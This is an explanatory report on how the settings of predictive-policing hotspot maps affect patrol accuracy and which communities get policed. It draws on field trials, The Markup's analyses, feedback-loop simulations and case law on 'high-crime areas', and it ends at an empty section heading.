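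Patrols can move from one day to the next, so a patrol map can follow short bursts of crime. A map made from two years of data could easily miss a burst that lasts three weeks. Santos and Santos (2020) ran a randomised trial of police responses to such bursts, which they call micro-time hot spots. Police made an average of five 20-minute visits a day to each hotspot for 19 days. At that rate, 60 officer-hours a day would cover 36 hotspots.

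Prevention work needs a longer time window than patrol, because the hotspot has to last longer than the work takes. The right scale for prevention depends on the cause of the crime, which may be one badly run building or an escape route that several streets share. For patrol, the amount of ground an officer can watch or walk in one visit usually limits the scale.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment, which ranked places by three years of crime and gave the most recent year the most weight. Officers patrolled 60 hotspots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23 per cent lower than in the comparison areas. A force with 60 officer-hours a day could staff fewer than four hotspots at that level. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues later found that the effect faded in beats that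 officers patrolled for 22 weeks. Even if a hotspot lasts for years, it may be better to move patrols around than to keep them in the same place.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues also ran their own trials, which compared the algorithm behind PredPol with police crime analysts. Two of the seven researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others advised it.

The algorithm and the analysts each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres wide, usually for a 12-hour shift. Each day, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received one set of boxes or the other, chosen at random. The maps looked identical apart from the boxes' locations, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. Since the number and size of the boxes were the same, the trial tested only their placement.

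To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the team also scored boxes that officers never saw, in the Southwest division of Los Angeles and in two parts of Kent, in south-east England. Afterwards, it scored simple maps that marked the 20 boxes with the most crime in the past week or the past three days. These are the hit rates:

| | Algorithm (365 days of data) | Analyst | Past 7 days | Past 3 days |
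|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The last two columns differ only in the data window. A week of data did better than three days in all three places, though the difference in Sevenoaks was only three crimes. The algorithm used a full year of data and did best, which suggests that older data helps even when the map is for the next day's patrol. But the longer window doesn't account for all of its lead, because the algorithm also gives extra weight to recent crimes. In Los Angeles, its score also comes from different days than the others.

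Mohler and colleagues say they chose the 365-day window subjectively. They chose 150 metres because it was the size of a city block in Foothill, one of the three divisions. They didn't test whether other values would have sent patrols to better places.

Officers stayed in a box for 20 minutes per visit on average and spent about 31 minutes a day in each box. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent. On days with the analysts' maps, the association was half as strong and not statistically significant.

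This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The difference between the two relationships is about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of nearly 0.7, so chance could easily account for it. In addition, the random draw decided which map officers used but not how long they patrolled. They went to the boxes when they had time, and they probably had more time on days with less crime. Some of the 7.4 per cent may reflect quiet days leading to more patrol.

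Comparing the randomly chosen days avoids that problem. In Foothill, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. With so few crimes, a real difference of several per cent could go undetected. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm's boxes were in better places than the analysts' boxes, but it doesn't show that officers prevented more crime by going there.

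### Shreveport and Philadelphia

The Shreveport experiment ran for 29 weeks in 2012. Three districts sent extra patrols to the model's red and orange cells, while three similar districts sent them to recent clusters of crime. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the forecasts.

The experiment is weak evidence about the maps because it had too few districts to detect a modest effect, the commanders used the maps differently, and patrol time fell sharply. In two districts under one commander, patrol cars didn't answer routine calls, and property crime fell 35 per cent relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. In the third district, patrols answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy, and crime did not change significantly. Patrol time across the three districts dropped from 1,144 officer-hours in August to 410 in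 September.

However, the police had compared two kinds of map before they began. Risk terrain modelling produced large, connected hotspots that officers mostly knew already. The police chose the other kind, which showed smaller, scattered hotspots, partly because it identified places they had overlooked. They made little use of kernel density estimation (KDE) because its hotspots covered whole neighbourhoods and rarely moved. A narrower bandwidth or a higher threshold might have made the KDE hotspots smaller.

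In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. A marked car patrolled those areas in the second group, and an unmarked car did in the third. The fourth group had no access to the forecasting software. Each shift had three forecast areas, each a 500-foot square. The experiment covered property crime for three months and violence for another three.

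The marked cars did best, with a 31 per cent reduction in property crime, but the researchers warn that statistical limitations prevent a firm conclusion. Neither of the other approaches reduced crime. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a US Justice Department rating, reports that violent crime rose significantly in the districts where officers were only told about the high-risk areas, and concludes that the experiment as a whole did not have its intended effect.

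Such trials are difficult in small areas because three squares of that size have so little crime in three months that even a large reduction may amount to only a few offences. The narrow settings that score well on the predictive accuracy index (PAI) therefore make it harder to find out whether patrols work.

None of these three experiments compared patrols guided by maps with different bandwidths, cell sizes or thresholds. Los Angeles kept the boxes the same size, Shreveport changed both the forecasting method and the tactics, and Philadelphia varied the tactics. The Los Angeles design could test settings, though. Each morning, an analyst could draw two maps with the same total area marked, one with a bandwidth of 100 metres and the other 300 metres, and choose at random which one officers use. A single city would probably need to do this for several years, since 510 days in Los Angeles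 were too few to distinguish the algorithm's results from the analysts'.

### Hot spots policing as a whole

Many more trials have compared extra police work in hotspots with ordinary policing. The College of Policing's summary of this research, updated in September 2026, uses two reviews. The larger one, with 65 studies, found a small but statistically significant reduction in crime. The more recent one, by Brandon Turchan and Anthony Braga (2024), combined 32 studies of violence and found a 24 per cent reduction. Problem-oriented policing in hotspots reduced violence by 35 per cent, and traditional policing there reduced it by 16 per cent.

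The first review may understate the effect by calling it small. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime* (2026) argues that the usual statistical measure is misleading for places, and puts the overall reduction in crime at 16 per cent. The effect may also look smaller because the comparison areas in most studies get some policing. *Testing Hot Spots Police Patrols Against No-Treatment Controls* compared patrolled London Underground platforms with unpatrolled ones and found an effect six times the average in the leading review.

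A common worry is displacement, in which offenders move to nearby streets. Only one study in the larger review found statistically significant displacement. On average, crime also fell slightly in the surrounding streets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For violence, Turchan and Braga found neither effect overall.

These findings are somewhat reassuring about the choice of settings. If the benefit of a patrol spreads to nearby streets, only part of that benefit may be lost when a map puts a hotspot a block away from the right place. Police in these studies also chose hotspots in many different ways, and crime still fell on average, so the strategy can't depend on one exact bandwidth. But we can't tell from an average across studies how much better the patrols would have worked with better maps.

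### The Plainfield test

The best-known criticism of the accuracy of patrol forecasts concerns Plainfield, New Jersey. The city's police bought Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, but told reporters that they had rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. This made Plainfield a useful place to test the forecasts, because police had done little in response to them that could affect their accuracy.

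The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined 23,760 forecasts from February to December 2018. A forecast counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the predicted box during the predicted shift. The reporters widened the boxes from about 500 feet to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, and excluded the few forecasts where an officer had been present.

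Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 per cent) were correct. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 per cent. The news story, headlined *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, said the algorithm was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

That percentage depends heavily on how many boxes the software marked. The software produced 80 forecasts a day for a city with about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4 per cent. In a trial that the algorithm's founders presented as a success, its unpatrolled boxes in the Southwest division of Los Angeles had about one crime for every hundred forecasts.

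The hit rate is a fairer measure of whether the boxes were in the right places. The boxes contained 20 of the 139 robberies and assaults (14 per cent) and 8 of the 116 burglaries (7 per cent). Plainfield covers about 15.6 square kilometres, so the enlarged robbery boxes took up roughly 2 per cent of the city at any moment and the burglary boxes just under 4 per cent. That gives a PAI of about 7 for robbery and assault, and about 2 for burglary. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is too harsh for robbery and assault but fair for burglary. With only eight burglary matches, even that small advantage could be luck.

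The match rule has other limits, several of which The Markup acknowledges. Police records leave out crimes that nobody reports, and Plainfield recorded only the most serious offence in each incident. The rule also counts a burglary forecast as wrong if a theft happened in the box instead, although an officer there might have deterred the theft. When the reporters counted any type of crime as a match, 18 per cent of forecasts were correct, but the matches included offences such as fraud that a patrol would be unlikely to prevent.

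The low success rate still matters to a force that has to staff the boxes. A 15-minute visit to each of the 80 would take 20 officer-hours a day, or about 175 hours for every crime that matched a forecast. Officers might also have known where to go without the software. Police in Elgin, Illinois, had stopped using it. In a 2019 thesis quoted by The Markup, Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that many officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

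### Stable cores and unstable margins

A defender of hotspot maps could argue that the choice of settings changes the marked areas but matters little for patrols. A city's worst places may have so much more crime than the rest that any sensible map includes them. Changing the settings would then affect only borderline areas, where one street is about as good a choice as another.

For the threshold, the first part is necessarily true, because raising it removes the least dense areas and keeps the rest. For other settings it needs evidence, and most of the available evidence is about change over time. In Los Angeles, 97 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were the same the next day, and 62 per cent were the same after 30 days. Shreveport's police stopped rerunning their model every week because the hotspots barely moved. Some of this stability comes from the method, though, because two maps made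 a month apart, each from 365 days of data, share 335 of those days.

Evidence from comparing different methods is less reassuring. In the Southwest division, only 9 per cent of the algorithm's and the analyst's boxes coincided, and in Kent about 14 per cent did. Random boxes would have coincided about 1 per cent of the time in Southwest and 0.1 per cent in Kent, so the overlap was small but greater than chance. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of a change in settings. The analysts chose boxes based on recent crimes or known offenders, which is a bigger change than a new bandwidth. Neighbouring boxes also counted as different places. In a comparison of the Southwest analyst's boxes with simple maps of recent crime, counting neighbouring boxes as matches raised the agreement from 28 to 47 per cent.

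Chainey's Newcastle maps come closer to a direct test, because they differ only in bandwidth and mark the same amount of ground. The results support the defence fairly well for assault but less well for burglary. The wide-bandwidth burglary map captured far fewer offences than the narrow one, so the places that changed were not equally good choices.

How much patrol time moves also depends on how the force divides it. Suppose new settings replace 10 of the 40 areas in the first example. If every area gets an equal share, 15 of the 60 officer-hours move. If the force instead divides time in proportion to recorded crime, and each of those 10 areas has half as much as each of the other 30, fewer than 9 hours move.

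An analyst can draw the map with a range of reasonable settings and count how many versions mark each area as high risk. The force could then patrol the areas marked in nearly every version and ask local officers about those marked in only some before sending patrols there.

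## Do the settings change which communities are policed?

An area that stays marked under every reasonable setting doesn't necessarily have a lot of crime. All the maps use the same police records, so if the records overstate crime on a street, every map may mark it.

Bias in the data is therefore a separate problem from the effect of the settings, since a new bandwidth could move patrols from one community to another even if the records were perfect. Biased records could also send patrols to the wrong place without any change in the settings, but the settings affect how much that bias matters.

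### Whose crimes reach the map

A crime appears on the map if someone reports it and the police record it, or if officers come across it themselves. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American survey figures for 2018. Victims reported 63 per cent of robberies and 61 per cent of aggravated assaults, but only 38 per cent of simple assaults and 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults.

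*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80 per cent of crime reports to victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent to police at the scene. For most offences, unequal reporting by the public therefore probably distorts the map more than the location of patrols does. Drug offences are different because there is usually no victim to call the police.

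It is hard to guess which communities report crime least. In a study of assaults that Akpinar and colleagues cite, the reporting rate was highest, at 44 per cent, when both victim and offender were Black, and between 25 and 33 per cent for other racial pairs. This was despite the often low trust in the police in Black neighbourhoods, which might be expected to reduce reporting.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

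Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, to measure how far unequal reporting can distort a map. They used a survey in which about 10,000 residents of 19 districts said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. The team generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones, and fed the rest into a model much like PredPol's. Each day, the model marked the 50 kilometre-wide cells with the highest predicted crime.

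Usaquén, which had the city's highest rate of victims and lowest rate of reporting, got only 20 per cent of the hotspots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, got 126 per cent. On average, the true crime rate had to be 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, as in Kennedy before the model marked a cell as a hotspot.

The threshold made the distortion worse. Victims in Kennedy were about twice as likely to report crimes as those in Usaquén, but the ratio of marked hotspots to the correct number was six times as high in Kennedy. A cell that falls just short of the top 50 gets no patrols from the map, so even a moderate difference in recorded crime can greatly change where police patrol.

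A simple moving average of past crime gave similar results, so the distortion didn't depend on the model. Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hotspots in most districts closer to the true number. But the adjusted predictions often marked the wrong cells, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets the missing crimes came from. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but warns that a difference is not proof of missing crime.

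### Bandwidth, data window and crime types

A wide bandwidth can extend a hotspot across a neighbourhood border. Suppose 20 crimes happen on a street corner 180 metres from the border, and none happen on the other side. With a quartic kernel, a threshold of 40 crimes per square kilometre and a bandwidth of 200 metres, the hotspot extends 169 metres from the corner and stops short of the border. With a bandwidth of 500 metres, it extends 263 metres and includes streets in the next neighbourhood that had no crime.

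A wider bandwidth extends the high-risk area around a crime hotspot into neighbouring streets, so its effect on communities depends on who lives nearby. If the hotspot is a corner in a nightlife district beside a poor housing estate, the wider bandwidth brings patrols onto the estate. Beside a wealthy street, it makes patrols look more evenly shared between rich and poor, although the added area has no crime to prevent.

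The data window determines how long past patrols affect the map. Suppose residents report 20 crimes a month in each of two neighbourhoods, A and B, and patrols in A find another 10. The police then move those patrols to B, where they also find 10 a month. On a map with a one-month window, B ranks above A after a month. With a twelve-month window, A stays ahead for six months. However, a longer window also reduces the effect of a brief burst of patrols.

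The choice of crime types determines how much the mapped data reflect police activity. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), an experiment in Pittsburgh, used serious offences whose reporting is less likely to depend on whether police are nearby. A map of drug arrests depends far more on where police already are. Even a modest change in the crime types used can redirect patrols. Jabri describes an American jurisdiction that added residential and commercial burglary to the five offences it used in PredPol, which changed the boxes that officers received.

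### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Residents report 40 crimes a month in each. Patrols find another 20 in total, in proportion to the time they spend in each place. In the first month, North happens to get 60 per cent of the patrols. What happens next depends on how the police use the records:

| How police divide the next month's patrols | North's share in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
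|---|---|---|---|
| All to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to all recorded crime | 60% | 52% | 50.4% |
| In proportion to crimes that patrols found | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Under the first rule, North has 60 recorded crimes a month and South has 40, so a feedback loop sends all the patrols to North indefinitely. Residents' reports gradually correct the imbalance under the second rule, but nothing corrects it under the third.

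A hotspot map with a threshold works more like the first rule, because areas just below the threshold get no extra patrols. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* summarises an example, a 2022 simulation in which Adriane Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random and sent police to the ten regions that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 days, but none formed when the team removed the feedback.

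The example leaves out deterrence. If patrols in North also prevented 25 of the 40 crimes that residents would have reported, North's total would be 35, below South's 40, and the patrols would move to South. The loop persists only if patrols add more crimes to the record than they prevent. Developers of forecasting software make this objection to the best-known studies of feedback, and some evidence supports it. Officers in the Pittsburgh experiment made only four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues.

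### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, made feedback loops a central issue. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by applying a national health survey to a simulated population of the city, then compared the estimate with drug arrests in 2010. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

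Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. They then assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

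PredPol replied that it used neither drug offences nor arrests. This is a good defence of the product as the company meant police to use it, but not of maps that include drug arrests. The Oakland comparison also has a weakness, because drug arrests can include arrests for selling, which may be more concentrated than use, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in drug crime. Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

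### A proof and a possible fix

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a feedback loop can run away even when two areas have nearly equal crime rates. In its model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

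Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in the first area and 11 per cent in the second. The second area's share of the officer's time approaches 100 per cent, although dividing the time in proportion to crime would give it only 52 per cent. The officer finds crime there slightly more often, so goes there more often and then finds even more.

Including crimes reported by residents makes a big difference to how patrols are divided. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, by which the area with more drug use should have got 57 per cent of patrols. When only crimes discovered by officers were counted, it got all of them. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives that area about 60 per cent, which is about three percentage points too high.

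Another version of the model gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round, which removed old crimes much like a limited data window does. The officer still ended up in one area, so shortening the data window may not break a feedback loop.

The proposed fix is to discard some of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often they patrol each area. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in one area and 10 per cent in another, the analyst drops 90 per cent of the crimes they find in the first and 10 per cent of those they find in the second. The analyst keeps all reports from the public. In simulations of PredPol with this change, each area's share of patrols fluctuated around the correct value.

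The fix works with any forecasting method, but police would need to know which crimes their own officers discovered. It also assumes that reported crime reflects true crime, which the Bogotá survey contradicts. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the fix might fail without that assumption.

### One month or one year of crime in Baltimore

The Baltimore simulation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* comes closest to directly testing how a setting affects different communities. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with KDE maps that used either the past month of crime or a longer history, which initially covered a year. They used each method to send officers to neighbourhoods for 300 simulated days from 1 January 2019.

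The crimes were real ones from police records, but after the first day each method could learn only from those that simulated officers detected or residents reported. With one officer in a neighbourhood, each crime there had a 50 per cent chance of detection, with two officers 75 per cent, and so on. The team ran every combination of three choices:

- 40 or 400 officers
- no reports from residents, or a 40 per cent chance that they reported each crime
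- all types of crime, or aggravated assault only

That made eight scenarios, which the team ran 20 times each. Accuracy was the share of all crimes that officers detected.

#### Four measures of fairness

The team measured fairness between racial groups and between individual neighbourhoods. It classed a neighbourhood as Black or white according to its largest racial group.

- **Racial gap in police share:** the difference between the average share of officers in Black neighbourhoods and in white ones.
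- **Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio:** the same comparison after dividing each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime.
- **Neighbourhood gap in police numbers:** the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and approaches 1 if a single neighbourhood has them all.
- **Neighbourhood gap in police-to-crime ratio:** the Gini coefficient of the ratios.

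These measures can conflict. If one neighbourhood has 30 crimes and another has 10, sending three officers to the first and one to the second gives both the same ratio of officers to crimes but different numbers of officers. Sending two to each does the opposite.

This table shows which method did best and worst most often in the eight scenarios:

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | PredPol (7 of 8) | One-month KDE (6 of 8) |
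| Racial gap, police share | PredPol (5 of 8) | One-year KDE (6 of 8) |
| Racial gap, police-to-crime ratio | PredPol (6 of 8) | One-year KDE (7 of 8) |
| Neighbourhood gap, police numbers | PredPol (6 of 8) | One-month KDE (8 of 8) |
| Neighbourhood gap, police-to-crime ratio | PredPol (6 of 8) | One-month KDE (8 of 8) |

Widening the KDE window from a month to a year improved accuracy and made policing fairer between neighbourhoods, but less fair between racial groups. To see how both can happen, suppose a city has two Black neighbourhoods, two white ones and ten officers. If one neighbourhood of each kind gets five officers and the others get none, the racial gap is zero, but the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between neighbourhoods, is 0.5. If the Black neighbourhoods get three officers each and the white ones two each, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.1, but the average Black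 neighbourhood has 50 per cent more officers than the average white one.

An analyst who checked only one kind of fairness could therefore choose a window that is less fair by the other. PredPol used about as much data as the one-year KDE map and usually had smaller racial gaps, so a long window doesn't have to be racially unfair. How the method weights older crimes also matters.

#### Changes over the 300 days

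PredPol had the best averages, but its fairness between neighbourhoods got worse over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for one-month KDE and three for one-year KDE. By the last day, one-year KDE was the most accurate method in six of the eight scenarios. A long window seems to slow the feedback loop, which would make sense if each day's detections make up a smaller part of the record.

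Racial gaps sometimes narrowed, but Semsar and colleagues warn against reading this as a lasting improvement. In those cases, patrols started by favouring one group and were shifting towards the other. The gap would shrink until it closed and could then grow in the opposite direction.

#### Different crimes, different neighbourhoods

The choice of crime types could reverse the direction of the bias. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time when PredPol used aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes included, Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly white, were among the places that most often got more than their share of police. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations.

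The simulation is good evidence that a setting can change which communities police patrol, but it doesn't reliably show how large the change would be in a real city. One officer found half of a neighbourhood's crimes, far more than any real patrol could, so the feedback is probably too strong. Patrols also never deterred crime, which strengthens the feedback further. The simulation used the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood and treated the original police records as a complete list of crimes. If those records already exaggerated crime in Black neighbourhoods, a map could look fair by these measures and still be biased.

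The team didn't vary the bandwidth or state which one it used, so its results can't show whether a wide bandwidth extends patrols from one community into another.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual forecasts, which Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) compared 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties with census data for block groups, which are clusters of blocks with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. For each place, the reporters looked at the 5 per cent of block groups with the most forecasts and asked who lived there:

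| Group | Places, of 38, where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas than overall |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 |

The pattern is clearest for white residents and for income. For Latino residents, 21 of 38 is barely more than half. Across all block groups, the links were fairly weak, and the median correlation with forecasts was 0.16 for the Black population and −0.26 for the white population.

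PredPol's boxes are much smaller than block groups, so analysing whole block groups could have hidden some of the disparity. The reporters checked 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. The opposite error is also possible. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for shopping-centre car parks and sports fields, but the analysis counted them as targeting the affluent white residents nearby.

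Some of the most striking forecast counts depended on how police had set up the software. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, had 12,187 forecasts in under two years. PredPol said police had created too many daily shifts, each with its own forecasts. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences, although PredPol said it told police not to include such offences.

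The analysis shows where the software recommended patrols, not where officers went. Most departments refused to release that information, and The Markup found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests in places that provided arrest data. The Markup also didn't compare the forecasts with how much crime each area had. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that areas with more boxes were those where residents reported more crime.

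### Victims live in the marked areas too

The journalist Jesse Singal made this objection at greater length in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. Black Americans are more often victims of violence than white Americans, so an accurate forecast should mark more places where Black Americans live. Singal also argued that differences in reporting are too small to explain the pattern. In a national survey covering 2006 to 2010, Black victims reported 54 per cent of violent crimes and white victims 46 per cent. But Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as white people to be victims of completed violent crimes in 2008. Combined, these figures would give a gap in reported crime of about 2.6 to 1, so unequal reporting exaggerates a difference that is mostly real.

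This is a strong argument against treating unequal forecasts as proof of bias. But national figures can't show that PredPol put its boxes in the right places in 38 towns. They also cover violence, whereas police used the software for car theft and burglary too.

Singal also objected to treating patrols only as a harm. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81 per cent of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. But people can want more patrols and fewer stops, and heavy policing can do serious harm. The Markup cites a study that found that extra policing of New York hotspots lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there.

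In 2018, researchers led by a founder of PredPol estimated that its algorithm would give Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The trade-off may not hold everywhere, since Semsar and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and racial fairness in Baltimore.

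### Arrests in Los Angeles

The most direct evidence on who gets arrested comes from a Los Angeles trial that randomly assigned officers either PredPol's map or an analyst's map each day. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days with each map. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. The study found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests, either across the three police divisions or inside the marked boxes. Total arrests in each division also didn't differ significantly.

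Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. These are the totals for the three divisions, with one division's figures adjusted for an unequal number of days:

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |

The Black share rose from 49 to 56 per cent, which could be chance. Brantingham and colleagues note that the boxes the algorithm marked also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, so they found no sign that officers arrested people more readily because the algorithm had marked the area.

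The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's didn't greatly change the ethnic make-up of arrests. It can't show that either map was fair, because both could have sent officers to the wrong communities to a similar degree. It also didn't count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and only about 1.6 per cent of the department's contacts with the public lead to an arrest. Each division got 20 boxes a day under either map, whereas a citywide map with a single threshold could give one division 50 boxes and another five. That would affect which communities police patrol much more than moving boxes within a division.

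## What does the sensitivity of the maps mean for public trust and accountability?

A resident who asks why officers patrol her street so often may hear that it is a hotspot. That is a good reason if the street has a lot of crime. It is a weaker one if the street is a hotspot only because an analyst chose a bandwidth of 500 metres instead of 200. Critics of the maps can turn this worry into an argument:

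1. Police use hotspot maps to justify giving some streets more attention than others.
2. The borders of the hotspots depend partly on settings that an analyst is free to choose.
3. Police seldom disclose those settings.
4. People in marked areas therefore can't tell how much of the extra policing comes from crime and how much from someone's choice.

The argument doesn't require the map to be inaccurate. A force with an excellent map could still owe residents an explanation of it.

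### How well the argument holds up

Police treat marked areas differently. Under Operation Impact, New York's police sent extra officers to high-crime areas called impact zones and encouraged them to stop people they suspected of crimes. MacDonald, Fagan and Geller found in *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City* that both stops and arrests increased in the zones. Not every map has such consequences. Police in Plainfield, for example, bought forecasts but rarely used them.

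Unequal police attention isn't unfair in itself. Weisburd (2016), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices*, stresses how concentrated crime is. If police patrolled every street equally, people on the worst streets would get the least protection for the risk they face. But this defence applies only to streets that actually have the most crime, which makes the choice of map settings more important.

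Good evidence shows that the choice of settings moves the borders of hotspots, but this matters more for some streets than for others. The 20 maps of Čukarica marked from 0.2 to 25 per cent of the area as high risk, but in Newcastle almost any map of assaults would mark the city centre. A resident at the edge of a hotspot has a much stronger complaint than one in the middle.

There is less evidence that police seldom disclose the settings, and most of it comes from individual cases. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), a federal appeal in the 4th Circuit about a street stop in Richmond, Virginia, Judge Wynn looked at a magazine article on the city's hotspot software. The article listed the software's inputs, which included past crimes, the weather and the phases of the moon, but did not explain how the software turned them into a map. EPIC's *Amicus Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), an American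 privacy group's court brief mainly about number-plate readers, also argues that predictive policing "shrouds decision-making".

Some details of how hotspot maps are made are public. The Home Office published the size of its hexagons and warned that its colour bands are uneven, and PredPol's founders published a version of their algorithm. Asking a sample of police forces for the settings behind their current maps would be a better test of transparency. Some forces might be unable to answer, because an analyst who accepts the software's default settings may never have written them down.

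Someone with the original crime records can redraw a hotspot map to check whether a street would still be a hotspot under other reasonable settings. Nobody can say that the street is, for instance, 70 per cent a hotspot because of crime, since every hotspot depends on both crime and settings. A resident who knows only the bandwidth can't redraw the map, which is a reason to give an independent person access to the records as well as publishing the settings.

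### What a "high-crime area" label can do in law

In the United States, calling a place a high-crime area can help make a stop lawful. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in crime. This is a lower standard than probable cause, which police need for an arrest.

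The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in a high-crime area is not enough for reasonable suspicion, but that officers may take it into account. In 1995, eight Chicago officers in four cars drove into an area known for drug dealing. Wardlow, who was standing beside a building with an opaque bag, looked at them and ran. Two officers caught him, felt the bag and found a loaded handgun. The justices ruled by five votes to four that the stop was lawful because he was in a high-crime area and had fled without provocation.

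In *Illinois v. Wardlow*, the US Supreme Court didn't define a high-crime area, though two Illinois courts had already disagreed about whether Wardlow was in one. Boddie's *Racially Territorial Policing in Black Neighborhoods* criticises the ruling for letting police stop people in areas that the police themselves define, often inaccurately.

If a court accepted a hotspot map as evidence that a police stop was lawful, the map's settings could affect the ruling. In the earlier example of a street corner with 20 crimes, widening the bandwidth from 200 to 500 metres moved the edge of the hotspot from 169 to 263 metres from the corner. A man standing 250 metres from the corner who ran when he saw a patrol car would be inside the hotspot only with the wider bandwidth. The analyst who chose that bandwidth months earlier, perhaps to make the map easier to read, would have helped decide whether the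 stop was lawful.

#### Maps or officers' intuition

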